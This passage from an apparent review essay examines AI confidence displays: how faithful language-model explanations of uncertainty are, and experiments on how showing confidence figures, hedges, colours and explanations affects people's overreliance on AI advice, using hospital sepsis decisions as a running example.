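An explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong about what made the model uncertain. Sun and colleagues tested this with a measure named Entropy-CCT. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, recorded how far the entropy moved, and checked whether the new explanation included the inserted word. If explanations are faithful, they should include words that changed the uncertainty a lot more often than words that hardly changed it. The score is a correlation:

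r = (Δ₁ − Δ₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Δ₁ is the average change in entropy when the explanation includes the word, Δ₀ is the average change when it doesn't, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and p is the share of explanations that include the word. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that whether the explanation includes a word is unrelated to the word's effect on entropy.

The researchers used 600 claims from HealthVer, a collection of health claims, and 600 from DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. They compared their method with a prompt that asked the model to point out the passages that shaped its uncertainty.

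| Model and collection | Asked to explain | Given passages | Given passages, with attention adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

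When the models were given only a request to explain, they scored below zero in all six settings, meaning that their explanations included influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. A developer who asks such a model why it is unsure, and shows users the reply, would therefore have no reason to believe the explanation.

The guided method did better in every setting, but its scores were still very low. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much the inserted words changed the entropy. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.10 bits and half of the explanations include the inserted word, a score of 0.10 means that the average change was 0.02 bits larger for words in the explanation than for the others (for example, 0.11 bits compared with 0.09). Four of the six scores in the last column were statistically significant, so the relationship probably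 exists, but significance does not show that it is strong enough to use. On health claims, the collection closest to a doctor's work, no score exceeded 0.033.

The test would give no credit to an explanation that described a real conflict between two trials but didn't repeat a stray adjective. It also ignores whether uncertainty rose or fell, so an explanation that a word made the model less sure would count as faithful even if the word made it more sure. A more direct test would remove the conflict that the explanation describes, for instance by deleting one of the trials, and check whether the entropy falls.

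The models also only partly followed their guidance. Their explanations covered at most 44% of the pairs of passages in the prompt, and at least 20% of the pairs they described were not among those supplied. Readers are unlikely to notice such faults. The 12 people who ranked the explanations slightly preferred the version without adjusted attention, which had lower faithfulness scores.

Sun and colleagues point out that conflicting evidence is only one source of uncertainty. A model may also be unsure because the evidence is thin, the model lacks background knowledge, or a document contradicts what it learned in training. Their method would have to explain uncertainty from all these sources through the passages it found.

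### Evidence from larger models

The experiments on praise and criticism, inflated confidence, and faithful explanations all used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Studies of internal computation also need open weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. Larger models could do better, and Sun and colleagues expect them to follow the supplied passages more closely, but they did not test any.

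The few comparisons across model sizes give limited support for that hope. Xia and colleagues tested models with up to 123 billion parameters and found that their three measures improved slightly with size, though the trend varied between models and between methods of producing the confidence figure. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, stated confidence correlated better with token confidence in larger base models, but not in larger assistants.

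Xia and colleagues tested GPT-4o, as did Kumaran and colleagues, but it is no longer a leading model. Rodionov and colleagues tested the more recent Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but reported how irrelevant text affected its accuracy and reasoning length, not its confidence. Its accuracy on the olympiad problems fell from 82.8% to 80.3%, less than for the open models they tested, and its reasoning became about 14% shorter. That suggests some resistance to irrelevant text, but a model can become too confident even if it stays accurate.

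A hospital can test how its own system behaves without access to the model's weights. Its staff could take 100 past records, ask the system for a diagnosis and a confidence figure for each, and repeat the requests after adding a remark, an irrelevant page or a second copy of a note. Because they know the final diagnoses, they could also check whether accuracy changed along with confidence.

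## Experiments on whether displaying confidence causes overreliance

Tests on a model can show what its confidence depends on, but not how people act when the display omits this information. Showing only a confidence figure could increase overreliance, because "90%" looks authoritative and gives users nothing to check, or reduce it, because users treat "60%" as a warning. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need to give two groups the same advice, show the confidence figure to only one, and compare how often each group follows wrong advice.

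Many experiments show every participant a confidence display. Some vary how accurate the display is, while others compare numbers with words or colours. Their results can help developers choose between displays, but they can't show whether users would do better without one.

### Confidence shown or hidden

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict, with a model's help, whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. Participants earned five cents for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

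The figures made people's trust follow the model's confidence more closely, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The paper suggests that the result may depend on whether people know things that can correct the model's mistakes. If the model shows 60% confidence for ten people and is right about six of them, a user who ignores it gains nothing unless they get at least seven right on their own. When these cases are hard for everyone, and not just for the model, an accurate warning doesn't help the user decide. A doctor who can examine the patient is better placed to correct the model than someone who sees only a table of census data. The experiment also varied two other things, which left only nine people in each of its eight conditions.

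*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes a later experiment in which the effect of showing confidence depended on the quality of the AI. In the experiment, 135 people sorted images blurred by noise into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. Participants answered alone, saw advice from one of three classifiers, and could then change their answer. After each image, they learned the correct category.

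| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence was displayed | Odds of switching to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, which look larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If 60% of final answers were correct without the display, a 23% decrease in the odds would lower that share to 54%, and a 14% increase would raise it to 63%.

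With the weakest classifier, people who saw its confidence changed their answers more often and were right less often than people who didn't, as one would expect if the display caused overreliance. But the confidence display shaded all the likely categories green, with darker shades for higher confidence, while the other group saw only the classifier's first choice. People may have changed their answers because the display gave them a second option to consider. The weakest classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of its poor calibration from that of its poor accuracy.

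In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of showing an AI's probabilities to people identifying plants and animals in 32 photographs. All 201 participants saw six possible labels in the order the AI ranked them, and about half also saw each label's probability, with a coloured bar. The group that saw probabilities got 57% of the photographs right, compared with 52% for the other group. The two groups' confidence in their own answers did not differ significantly, at 58% with probabilities and 56% without.

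This counts in favour of showing numbers, but higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less overreliance. The AI's first label was right for 19 of the 32 photographs (59%), so somebody who always chose it would have beaten both groups. The probabilities could have raised accuracy by making people follow the AI more selectively, or by making them follow it more often, including when it was wrong. Accuracy rose more on plants (from 46% to 53%) than on animals (from 59% to 63%), which fits the second explanation because participants said they knew less about plants.

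### Accurate and misleading confidence

Experimenters can isolate the effect of displayed confidence by keeping the advice the same and changing only the confidence shown beside it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with a task in which people identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's advice and confidence, and then made a final choice. The confidence appeared as a percentage with a pointer on a colour bar. The 126 participants were divided into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

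| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

When the AI displayed confidence that was ten points too high, overreliance rose considerably, even though the advice was no worse. Confidence that was ten points too low raised underreliance, and each error cut the benefit of the AI by more than a third. The differences between the groups are easier to interpret than the rates, which cannot all refer to the same set of cases. A group that adopted 27% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice could not have adopted 57% overall.

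Most people didn't notice that the confidence was misleading. Only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Participants had practised on ten photographs, but nobody told them which answers were right, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Doctors are often in the same position, because the final diagnosis may come days later or on another ward.

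Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answers during practice.

| People with the overconfident AI | No warning or feedback | Warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Advice adopted | 69.6% | 46.1% |
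| Overreliance rate | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Underreliance rate | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning and feedback reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and accuracy hardly changed. People should have lowered the figures by about ten points without trusting the AI's predictions any less, since the predictions were exactly as good as before. But they lost trust in the predictions too. The experiment cannot show whether the warning or the feedback caused this, because everybody got both. The comparison between the two columns is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

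"Well calibrated" here meant only that the average confidence matched the overall accuracy. A system can meet that condition even if its answers at 85% confidence are no more accurate than its answers at 55%. The experiment therefore tested whether the general level of the confidence figures affects people, not how much people gain from figures that separate good advice from bad.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The AI described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident instead of giving a number. On eight puzzles, its confidence matched its correctness, meaning that it was highly confident when right and slightly confident when wrong. On seven, the

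 reverse was true, and on the other five it was moderately confident. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when confidence matched correctness, but by only two points when it didn't.

The paper calls the eight matching answers "calibrated", but calibration can only be judged across many answers. A calibrated system is still wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and this experiment would count each of those errors as "miscalibrated". The gap between 20 and two points therefore compares advice whose confidence label matched whether it was correct with advice whose label didn't. It doesn't predict how much a hospital would gain by calibrating a system, because a calibrated system would still make some confident errors.

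Fregosi and colleagues measured overreliance by dividing how often people gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice by how often they kept it. This ratio was 0.46 for both "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both "calibrated" and low-confidence advice. The numbers match because wrong advice counted as "miscalibrated" when it was labelled high confidence, so both comparisons use the same cases. The experiment thus shows that labelling a wrong answer high confidence makes people more likely to adopt it than labelling it low confidence. It had no condition without a label, so it can't show which of the two labels changed people's behaviour.

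All participants also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles' difficulty could explain some of the difference. But the usefulness ratings suggest that the label had its own effect. On a scale from one to four, people rated advice labeled high-confidence as more useful than advice labeled low-confidence (2.48 against 1.87). Whether the label matched the advice's correctness made a much smaller difference (2.21 against 2.09).

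An AI's high confidence can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment on explanations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Whether the AI's advice was correct made only about half as much difference. People who feel sure are less likely to look for a mistake, although this experiment did not measure that.

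### Confidence when the user and the AI disagree

A confidence score matters most when it can change the user's mind, usually when the user and the AI disagree. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied such cases in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Human teams gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and short explanations, and then made a final choice. When the players and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to choose between their answers was hardly better than chance.

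In one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly said nitrogen. One agent also said nitrogen, with 87% confidence, but the other made an arithmetical mistake and said carbon, with a higher confidence of 93%. The players kept their answer. Different people had built the agents from different language models, so there was little reason to expect 93% from one to mean a higher chance of being right than 87% from the other.

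Measuring discrimination across all questions could hide this problem. On easy questions, the players and the agents tend to agree, and the agents can be confident and right. Those questions raise the confidence figures' overall score, but the players don't need help with them. A hospital that tests a system should therefore also calculate discrimination for the cases where the system disagrees with the doctor's first opinion.

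The players still made few serious mistakes, missing correct advice in 3.9% of the opportunities and following misleading advice in 1.7%. But when one agent agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Every team saw confidence scores, so Gor and colleagues cannot say how the players would have done without them.

### Fewer errors overall but more confident ones

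Displaying confidence sometimes improves decisions, even though people adopt more wrong answers when the confidence is high. These findings seem to conflict, but an invented example shows how both can be true.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them, of which five are wrong, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 20 are wrong, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. One user cannot see the confidence figures and adopts 70% of all the answers. Another user can see them and adopts 95% of the answers with 90% confidence and 40% of those with 60% confidence.

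| Answers adopted | Figures hidden | Figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at 90% | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Wrong answers at 60% | 14 | 8 |
| All wrong answers | 17.5 | 12.75 |
| Correct answers | 52.5 | 54.75 |

The user who sees the confidence figures adopts fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. But they also adopt more of the confident errors, because they trust the 90% figure and cannot identify the five answers that are wrong. Researchers would therefore find that the display reduces overreliance if they counted all errors, but increases it if they counted only errors made with high confidence.

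Now suppose that half of the answers at 90% are wrong, and the users behave as before.

| Answers adopted | Figures hidden | Figures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at 90% | 17.5 | 23.75 |
| Wrong answers at 60% | 14 | 8 |
| All wrong answers | 31.5 | 31.75 |
| Correct answers | 38.5 | 35.75 |

The benefit has gone. The user who sees the figures adopts slightly more wrong answers and nearly three fewer correct ones.

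Milder overconfidence only reduces the benefit of showing the figures. If 15 of the answers at 90% were wrong, the totals would be 24.5 with the figures hidden and 22.25 with them shown. The totals are equal when 24 of the 50 are wrong. The answers at 90% are then right 52% of the time, so they are less reliable than the answers at 60%. For these users, showing the figures therefore increases total overreliance only after the figures have begun to rank the answers in the wrong order. The weakest classifier in the noisy-image experiment may have come close to ranking its answers in the wrong order, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did not test this.

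The totals treat all errors as equally harmful. A doctor who doubts an answer at 60% but adopts it anyway may order another test and catch the mistake, while a doctor who sees 90% may stop investigating. In the first table, a confident error would have to do almost five times as much harm as any other error before the user who sees the figures did more total harm than the user who doesn't. The experiments described here did not measure this ratio, and the users' adoption rates are invented. With real rates, a hospital could fill in the same table for its own system.

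### Numbers, words and colours

Reliance could depend on a display's format as well as its accuracy. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are more careful when a language model hedges in ordinary sentences. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the others saw answers from a real AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but…").

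First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%. They could search the internet and did so for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% among people who saw answers without hedges. Much of the overreliance in this experiment may therefore have come from people not searching once they had an answer.

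An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got wrong from those it got right.

| | Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong final answers when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35% | 22% |
| AI that never hedged | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| General group, answer without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
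| General group, answer with a hedge | 52% | 17% |

Hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People in the first-person group were also more careful with answers without a hedge, perhaps because the hedges in other answers had reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were correct. They could still help because the AI was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, hedges prevented about eight errors per 100 wrong answers and caused about three per 100 correct ones. At these rates, hedging would improve accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower accuracy by about two points.

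Hedges can do better if they depend on the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured how confident people were in models' answers when the explanations were worded differently. The researchers then applied a rule to the results they had already collected, selecting the wording according to the model's confidence. With the selected explanations, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three language models in the study, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. The analysis covers only what people believed and does not show how often they would act on a wrong answer.

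Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared numbers with colours in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. In their experiment, 104 people answered customers' emails by choosing one of eight prepared replies ranked by an AI. One group saw a decimal such as 0.57 beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the correct reply first for eight emails and second for the other two.

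Neither format was better for both of the AI's errors. For one email, the AI gave the wrong reply a confidence of 0.57 and the correct one 0.43, and the traffic-light format showed both as yellow. Only 35 of the 53 people who saw decimals chose correctly, compared with 45 of the 51 who saw traffic lights. People seem to have read the modest difference between the decimals as a clear recommendation, while two yellow lights signaled that they should decide for themselves.

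For the other email, the wrong reply had a score of 0.50 and a yellow light, while the correct one had 0.24 and a red light. Of the 53 people who saw decimals, 51 were right, compared with only 43 of the 51 who saw lights, perhaps because red looked like a prohibition. (The paper is inconsistent about which of two emails this was, but people who saw decimals did better on both.) The AI made only two errors, so the difficulty of each email could easily have affected the result. Still, the example suggests that developers should check where a colour scale puts its boundaries, because similar scores can get different colours and different scores can get the same colour.

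Markus and colleagues note that users often prefer numerical probabilities because they seem precise. This preference doesn't show that precision makes people follow wrong advice. Researchers could test that by showing one group "87%" and another "about 90%" for the same answers and comparing how often each group adopts the wrong ones, but none of the experiments described here did so.

### Why calibrated figures can still lead to bad decisions

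*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) considers users who, if they would act at a given level of confidence, would also act if their own confidence, the system's confidence or both were higher. The paper proves that in some situations every decision rule with this property is worse than the best possible rule, even though the system is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative.

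An example with 400 patients on the ward shows how this can happen. Before looking at the system, the doctor has a low or a high suspicion of sepsis for each patient. The table gives the share of patients who have sepsis.

| Doctor's suspicion | System shows 30% | System shows 50% | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| High | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 60% |
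| All patients | 30% | 50% | 40% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients it rates at 30% have sepsis and 50% of those it rates at 50% do. The doctor's suspicion is also useful, because patients for whom it is high have sepsis three times as often as those for whom it is low. But when the doctor's suspicion is low, a patient rated at 50% is less likely to have sepsis than one rated at 30%.

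The reason could be information that the doctor has and the system lacks. Suppose the system shows 50% mainly for patients with high lactate. Some of them have just had a seizure, which can also raise lactate, and the doctor knows this but the system has no record of it. A low suspicion is therefore well founded in the 50% group, but the suspicion makes no difference in the 30% group, where the doctor has no such knowledge.

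With the harms used earlier, one unit for treating a healthy patient and four for missing a case of sepsis, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of sepsis is above 20%. When the doctor's suspicion is low, that means treating patients when the model's displayed confidence is 30% and waiting when it is 50%. Few doctors would discover this rule, and most would think it absurd. Following it would reduce the total harm to 110 units, compared with 160 if they treated all 200 patients with low suspicion or waited with all of them.

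Better training on the same inputs would not solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the system's confidence equals the true probability given those inputs. Their proof does not show how common such cases are on real wards.

They propose a further requirement, called human alignment. The chance of the outcome should never fall when the user's confidence, the system's confidence or both rise. If this holds exactly, some rule that follows the simple principle is also the best possible rule. If it fails by at most a small amount α, leaving aside a small share of cases that also depends on α, the best simple rule loses at most

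α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

Here u(t, y) is the value of the result, where t is 1 if the doctor treats and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. With the harms above, the limit is 5.5α units of harm per patient, or 0.11 units when α is 0.02.

Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the figures separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the doctor would first enter their level of suspicion, and the system would then show 10% instead of 50% when suspicion is low and 90% when it is high. A doctor who treats above 20% would then make the best decision every time. However, the doctor has to form and record an opinion before seeing the figure. Across four tasks with real decision-makers, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people made better decisions where the figures were better aligned. This evidence is suggestive,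 because the tasks also differed in other ways.

Showing what the confidence depends on might help in another way. A doctor who saw that the 50% depended mainly on lactate could connect the lactate with the seizure and discount the figure. The theorem doesn't cover such displays, so only experiments that add reasons or sources can show whether users make the connection.

### Evidence on numeric displays

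Only part of this evidence helps developers decide whether to print "90%" beside an answer. Several experiments displayed confidence as shades, labels or sentences instead of numbers. Others combined a percentage with a coloured bar, so the colour may have caused some of the effect.

Experiments comparing confidence numbers with no numbers have mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found no improvement in accuracy, while Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues found a five-point improvement. Kim and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence improved people's performance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites 2022 work by Barbosa and colleagues in which probabilities beside a model's labels for animal images did not significantly help people match their trust to the model's performance, and sometimes made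 them more sceptical. According to Markus and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that percentages had limited effects on reliance when people also saw the model's overall accuracy. These results concern average accuracy, trust or reliance in general, so they don't show whether numbers make people adopt more wrong advice.

The best evidence that displaying a confidence figure can cause overreliance comes from the first experiment by Li and colleagues. The advice was equally good in every group, but people who saw higher figures adopted more wrong answers. However, the comparison group saw a more accurate figure rather than no figure, so the experiment is evidence about misleading figures, not about displaying confidence in general.

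Making numbers more accurate may also change behaviour less than developers expect. Nizri and colleagues showed people the probability that it would rain or that a borrower would repay a loan, and asked what they would do. Calibrating the probabilities was not enough to bring people's decisions into closer agreement with them. The researchers attribute this to prospect theory, a theory of how people make decisions under risk, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. Its formula for the perceived probability is

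w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71 for Americans. At that value, people treat 90% like 79% and 10% like 17%. The researchers displayed more extreme numbers to cancel out this effect. People's decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely, but their stated trust in the model did not change.

This correction would be risky in a hospital. To make a probability of 80% feel like 80%, the display would have to show more than 90%, and a doctor who takes numbers literally would then be overconfident. Following a prediction more closely also helps only when the prediction is good. If the ward's figures depend on a wrong assumption about how common sepsis is, a display that makes doctors follow them more closely will make their decisions worse.

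An experiment that directly tested whether displaying numerical confidence causes overreliance would give three groups identical advice, showing one group no confidence, one calibrated percentages, and one percentages that are too high. Researchers would ask participants for their own answers before showing the advice, then count how often they adopted wrong advice at each confidence level. None of the experiments described here does all of this, and most tested members of the public on low-stakes tasks.

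Until such results exist, a hospital can at least check its own figures before displaying them. If patients given a figure of 90% have sepsis no more often than patients given 60%, the hospital should not display the figures. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest hiding confidence when calibration is poor, but Li and colleagues object that users then lose a useful warning. That objection is strongest when the figures are too high but still rank patients correctly, because developers can recalibrate them and keep the warning.

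## Experiments on displaying what a confidence figure depends on

A doctor who sees only "sepsis, 50%" knows that the diagnosis is uncertain. If the display adds that the figure depends mainly on the transfer note, the doctor also knows to call the other hospital. The main argument for displaying dependencies is that people who know the cause of a doubt know what to check. The main objection is that explanations give a busy reader more to take in and may make a wrong answer look more convincing.

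Experiments can test both claims if some of the advice is wrong and participants are free to reject it. Not all experiments on these displays meet both conditions.

### Understanding and trust without decisions

Le and colleagues tested their counterfactual explanations of confidence in two experiments, each with 90 online workers split into three groups of 30. A model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 in one experiment and whether employees would leave their company in the other. The control group saw people's details and the model's predictions. The other two groups also saw how the confidence score changed when a detail changed, one in a table of examples and the other in a graph.

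Participants answered ten questions. Each question described three people and asked for which one the model would be most confident. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the model. The 2022 version gives the size of each effect as a rank correlation:

| Compared with no explanation | Understanding, income | Understanding, employees | Trust, income | Trust, employees |
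|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of examples | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Graph | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

A value of 0 means no difference between the groups, and 1 means everybody with an explanation scored higher than everybody without one. At 0.41, a random person from the table group would outscore a random person from the control group about 70% of the time.

The effects on understanding are large, but the control group never saw a confidence score and had to guess what influenced it. The explanations often came close to giving the answer. For example, one table showed the model's confidence for a service worker, a skilled specialist and a manager, and participants had to answer a question about three other people with the same occupations. Le and colleagues also labelled participants' written reasons. For correct answers about categorical features, such as occupation, about 92%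 of the labels recorded that people had worked from the examples shown without mentioning a general pattern.

The experiments therefore show mainly that people can read these displays, though some misread them. In the employee experiment, job level appeared as a number, and many participants assumed that confidence rose steadily with job level, although in one question confidence peaked at level 2. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 labelled errors about such features in the table group and 21 of the 27 in the graph group. Nobody made this assumption in the income experiment, where categories had names. Numbering hospital wards from 1 to 9 could cause the same confusion.

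The reported p-values make the trust results look stronger than they are. With one trust score for each of 30 people per group, a rank correlation of 0.21 would give a p-value of about 0.16, but the 2022 version reports p < 0.001. The trust scale combined eight ratings, and counting each rating as a separate observation would produce such a low value. That would overstate the evidence, because one person's ratings tend to be correlated. The other three effects on trust would remain significant with one score per person.

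Participants in these experiments did not have to decide whether to follow a prediction, so even a well-established rise in trust would not show that people made better decisions. Le and colleagues suggest studying decision-making in later experiments. The experiments also had no group that saw confidence scores without an explanation, so they cannot show whether the explanations or the scores themselves raised trust.

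### Five experts and wrong predictions about blood cells

Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to judge a model's predictions, some of which were wrong, for nine images of blood cells each. The experts saw each image with the prediction and its uncertainty score, and stated how much they agreed. They then saw an explanation from egRUE, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to the uncertainty, and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

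The nine images fell into three groups of three:

| Prediction | Uncertainty score | Reported change in confidence after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Low | Tended to rise |
| Wrong | High | Tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | Mixed, with four increases in 15 responses |

The five experts gave 30 responses to wrong predictions and agreed with the model in 12 of them. Wang and colleagues rightly conclude that an uncertainty score alone does not prevent overreliance. However, half of these responses concerned predictions with a low uncertainty score, which gave the experts no warning. An explanation would be most valuable in those cases, because nothing else on the display suggests an error.

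In those cases, the explanation made experts more confident in a wrong prediction four times. Each time, the expert said the highlighted parts matched their own sources of doubt. Wang and colleagues treat this as a partial defence of the method. It could also be the persuasion that critics of explanations expect. An expert who sees that the model is uncertain about the right part of a cell may conclude that it understands the image and trust its answer more.

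The study's small sample and two missing control groups limit what it can support. If the 30 responses were independent, the agreement rate of 40% (12 responses) would have a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%. But the responses came from only five people, so the true uncertainty is larger, and one credulous expert could have supplied up to half of the agreements. No group judged the images without a score, so some experts might have made the same mistake from the image alone. No group looked at the images again without an explanation, so a second look might also have changed some experts' minds.

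Wang and colleagues measured agreement only before the explanation. Afterwards, they asked whether confidence had changed, which doesn't show whether any expert would have changed a diagnosis. The choice of images also favoured the method, because every prediction with high uncertainty was wrong. Any explanation that made experts more doubtful about uncertain predictions would therefore have looked helpful. On a real ward, many uncertain predictions are correct, and the same explanation might lead doctors to reject the correct ones.

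### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty in fact-checking

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a proper comparison group in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people recruited online to imagine publishing assessments of whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents the model had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

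The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three displays:

- **Uncertainty explanation** (70 people). The text described which passages in the documents had raised or lowered the model's certainty.
- **Verdict explanation** (69 people). The text described which passages supported the verdict.
- **No explanation** (69 people). The text only repeated the verdict and the certainty.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in building it. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation was that the claim distorted a quotation about badly placed windmills. The uncertainty explanation matched fragments of text, and one of its three points was that "expended to" in a document agreed with "invested in building" in the claim. A fact-checker could look up the quotation, but the point about "expended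 to" seems to give them nothing to check.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Reported using the documents in a decision | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
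| Trust in the system (10 to 50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

If the right choice is to use a correct verdict and to research a wrong one, the three groups chose correctly in 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of cases, so the explanations made almost no difference to how often people chose correctly. The experiment did not measure how accurately people judged the claims, because participants never said whether they thought a claim was true.

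They made no significant difference to overreliance either (p = 0.307), according to the version of the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A moderate effect is still possible. Working back from the reported test, the uncertainty explanations could have lowered the use of wrong verdicts by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 6, compared with no explanation. The type of explanation also did not affect people's confidence in their decisions or their trust. (The thesis calls the trust scale a measure of "subjective reliance", since several of its questions ask whether people would depend on the system.)

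The clearest effect on behaviour was that fewer people opened all the documents when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% did, compared with a little over half in the other two groups. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations often gave people enough information to decide. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, although neither improved their choices.

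Reading the documents may have protected people from persuasive explanations, as Warren and colleagues suggest. People accepted the verdict 50% of the time when they reported using the documents, compared with 64% when they did not. However, people chose whether to use the documents, and those who already doubted a verdict had more reason to do so. Every group had access to the documents and saw the certainty figure, so the experiment cannot show the effect of providing either one.

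### Whether the explanations described true dependencies

The uncertainty explanations may have failed to help because they were wrong about what caused the uncertainty. Warren and colleagues generated them with the CLUE method for language models, using Qwen2.5-14B on claims from the DRUID collection. That combination scored only about 0.10 in Sun and colleagues' test of faithfulness. Warren and colleagues also edited some explanations by hand, for example to mention the certainty percentage, which made them clearer but could not make them more faithful.

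A null result with explanations that misstate what a confidence figure depends on is weak evidence against displaying the true dependencies. If a display directs a doctor to the transfer note when the figure depends on the lactate reading, and the doctor does not improve, we learn little about the effect of a correct display.

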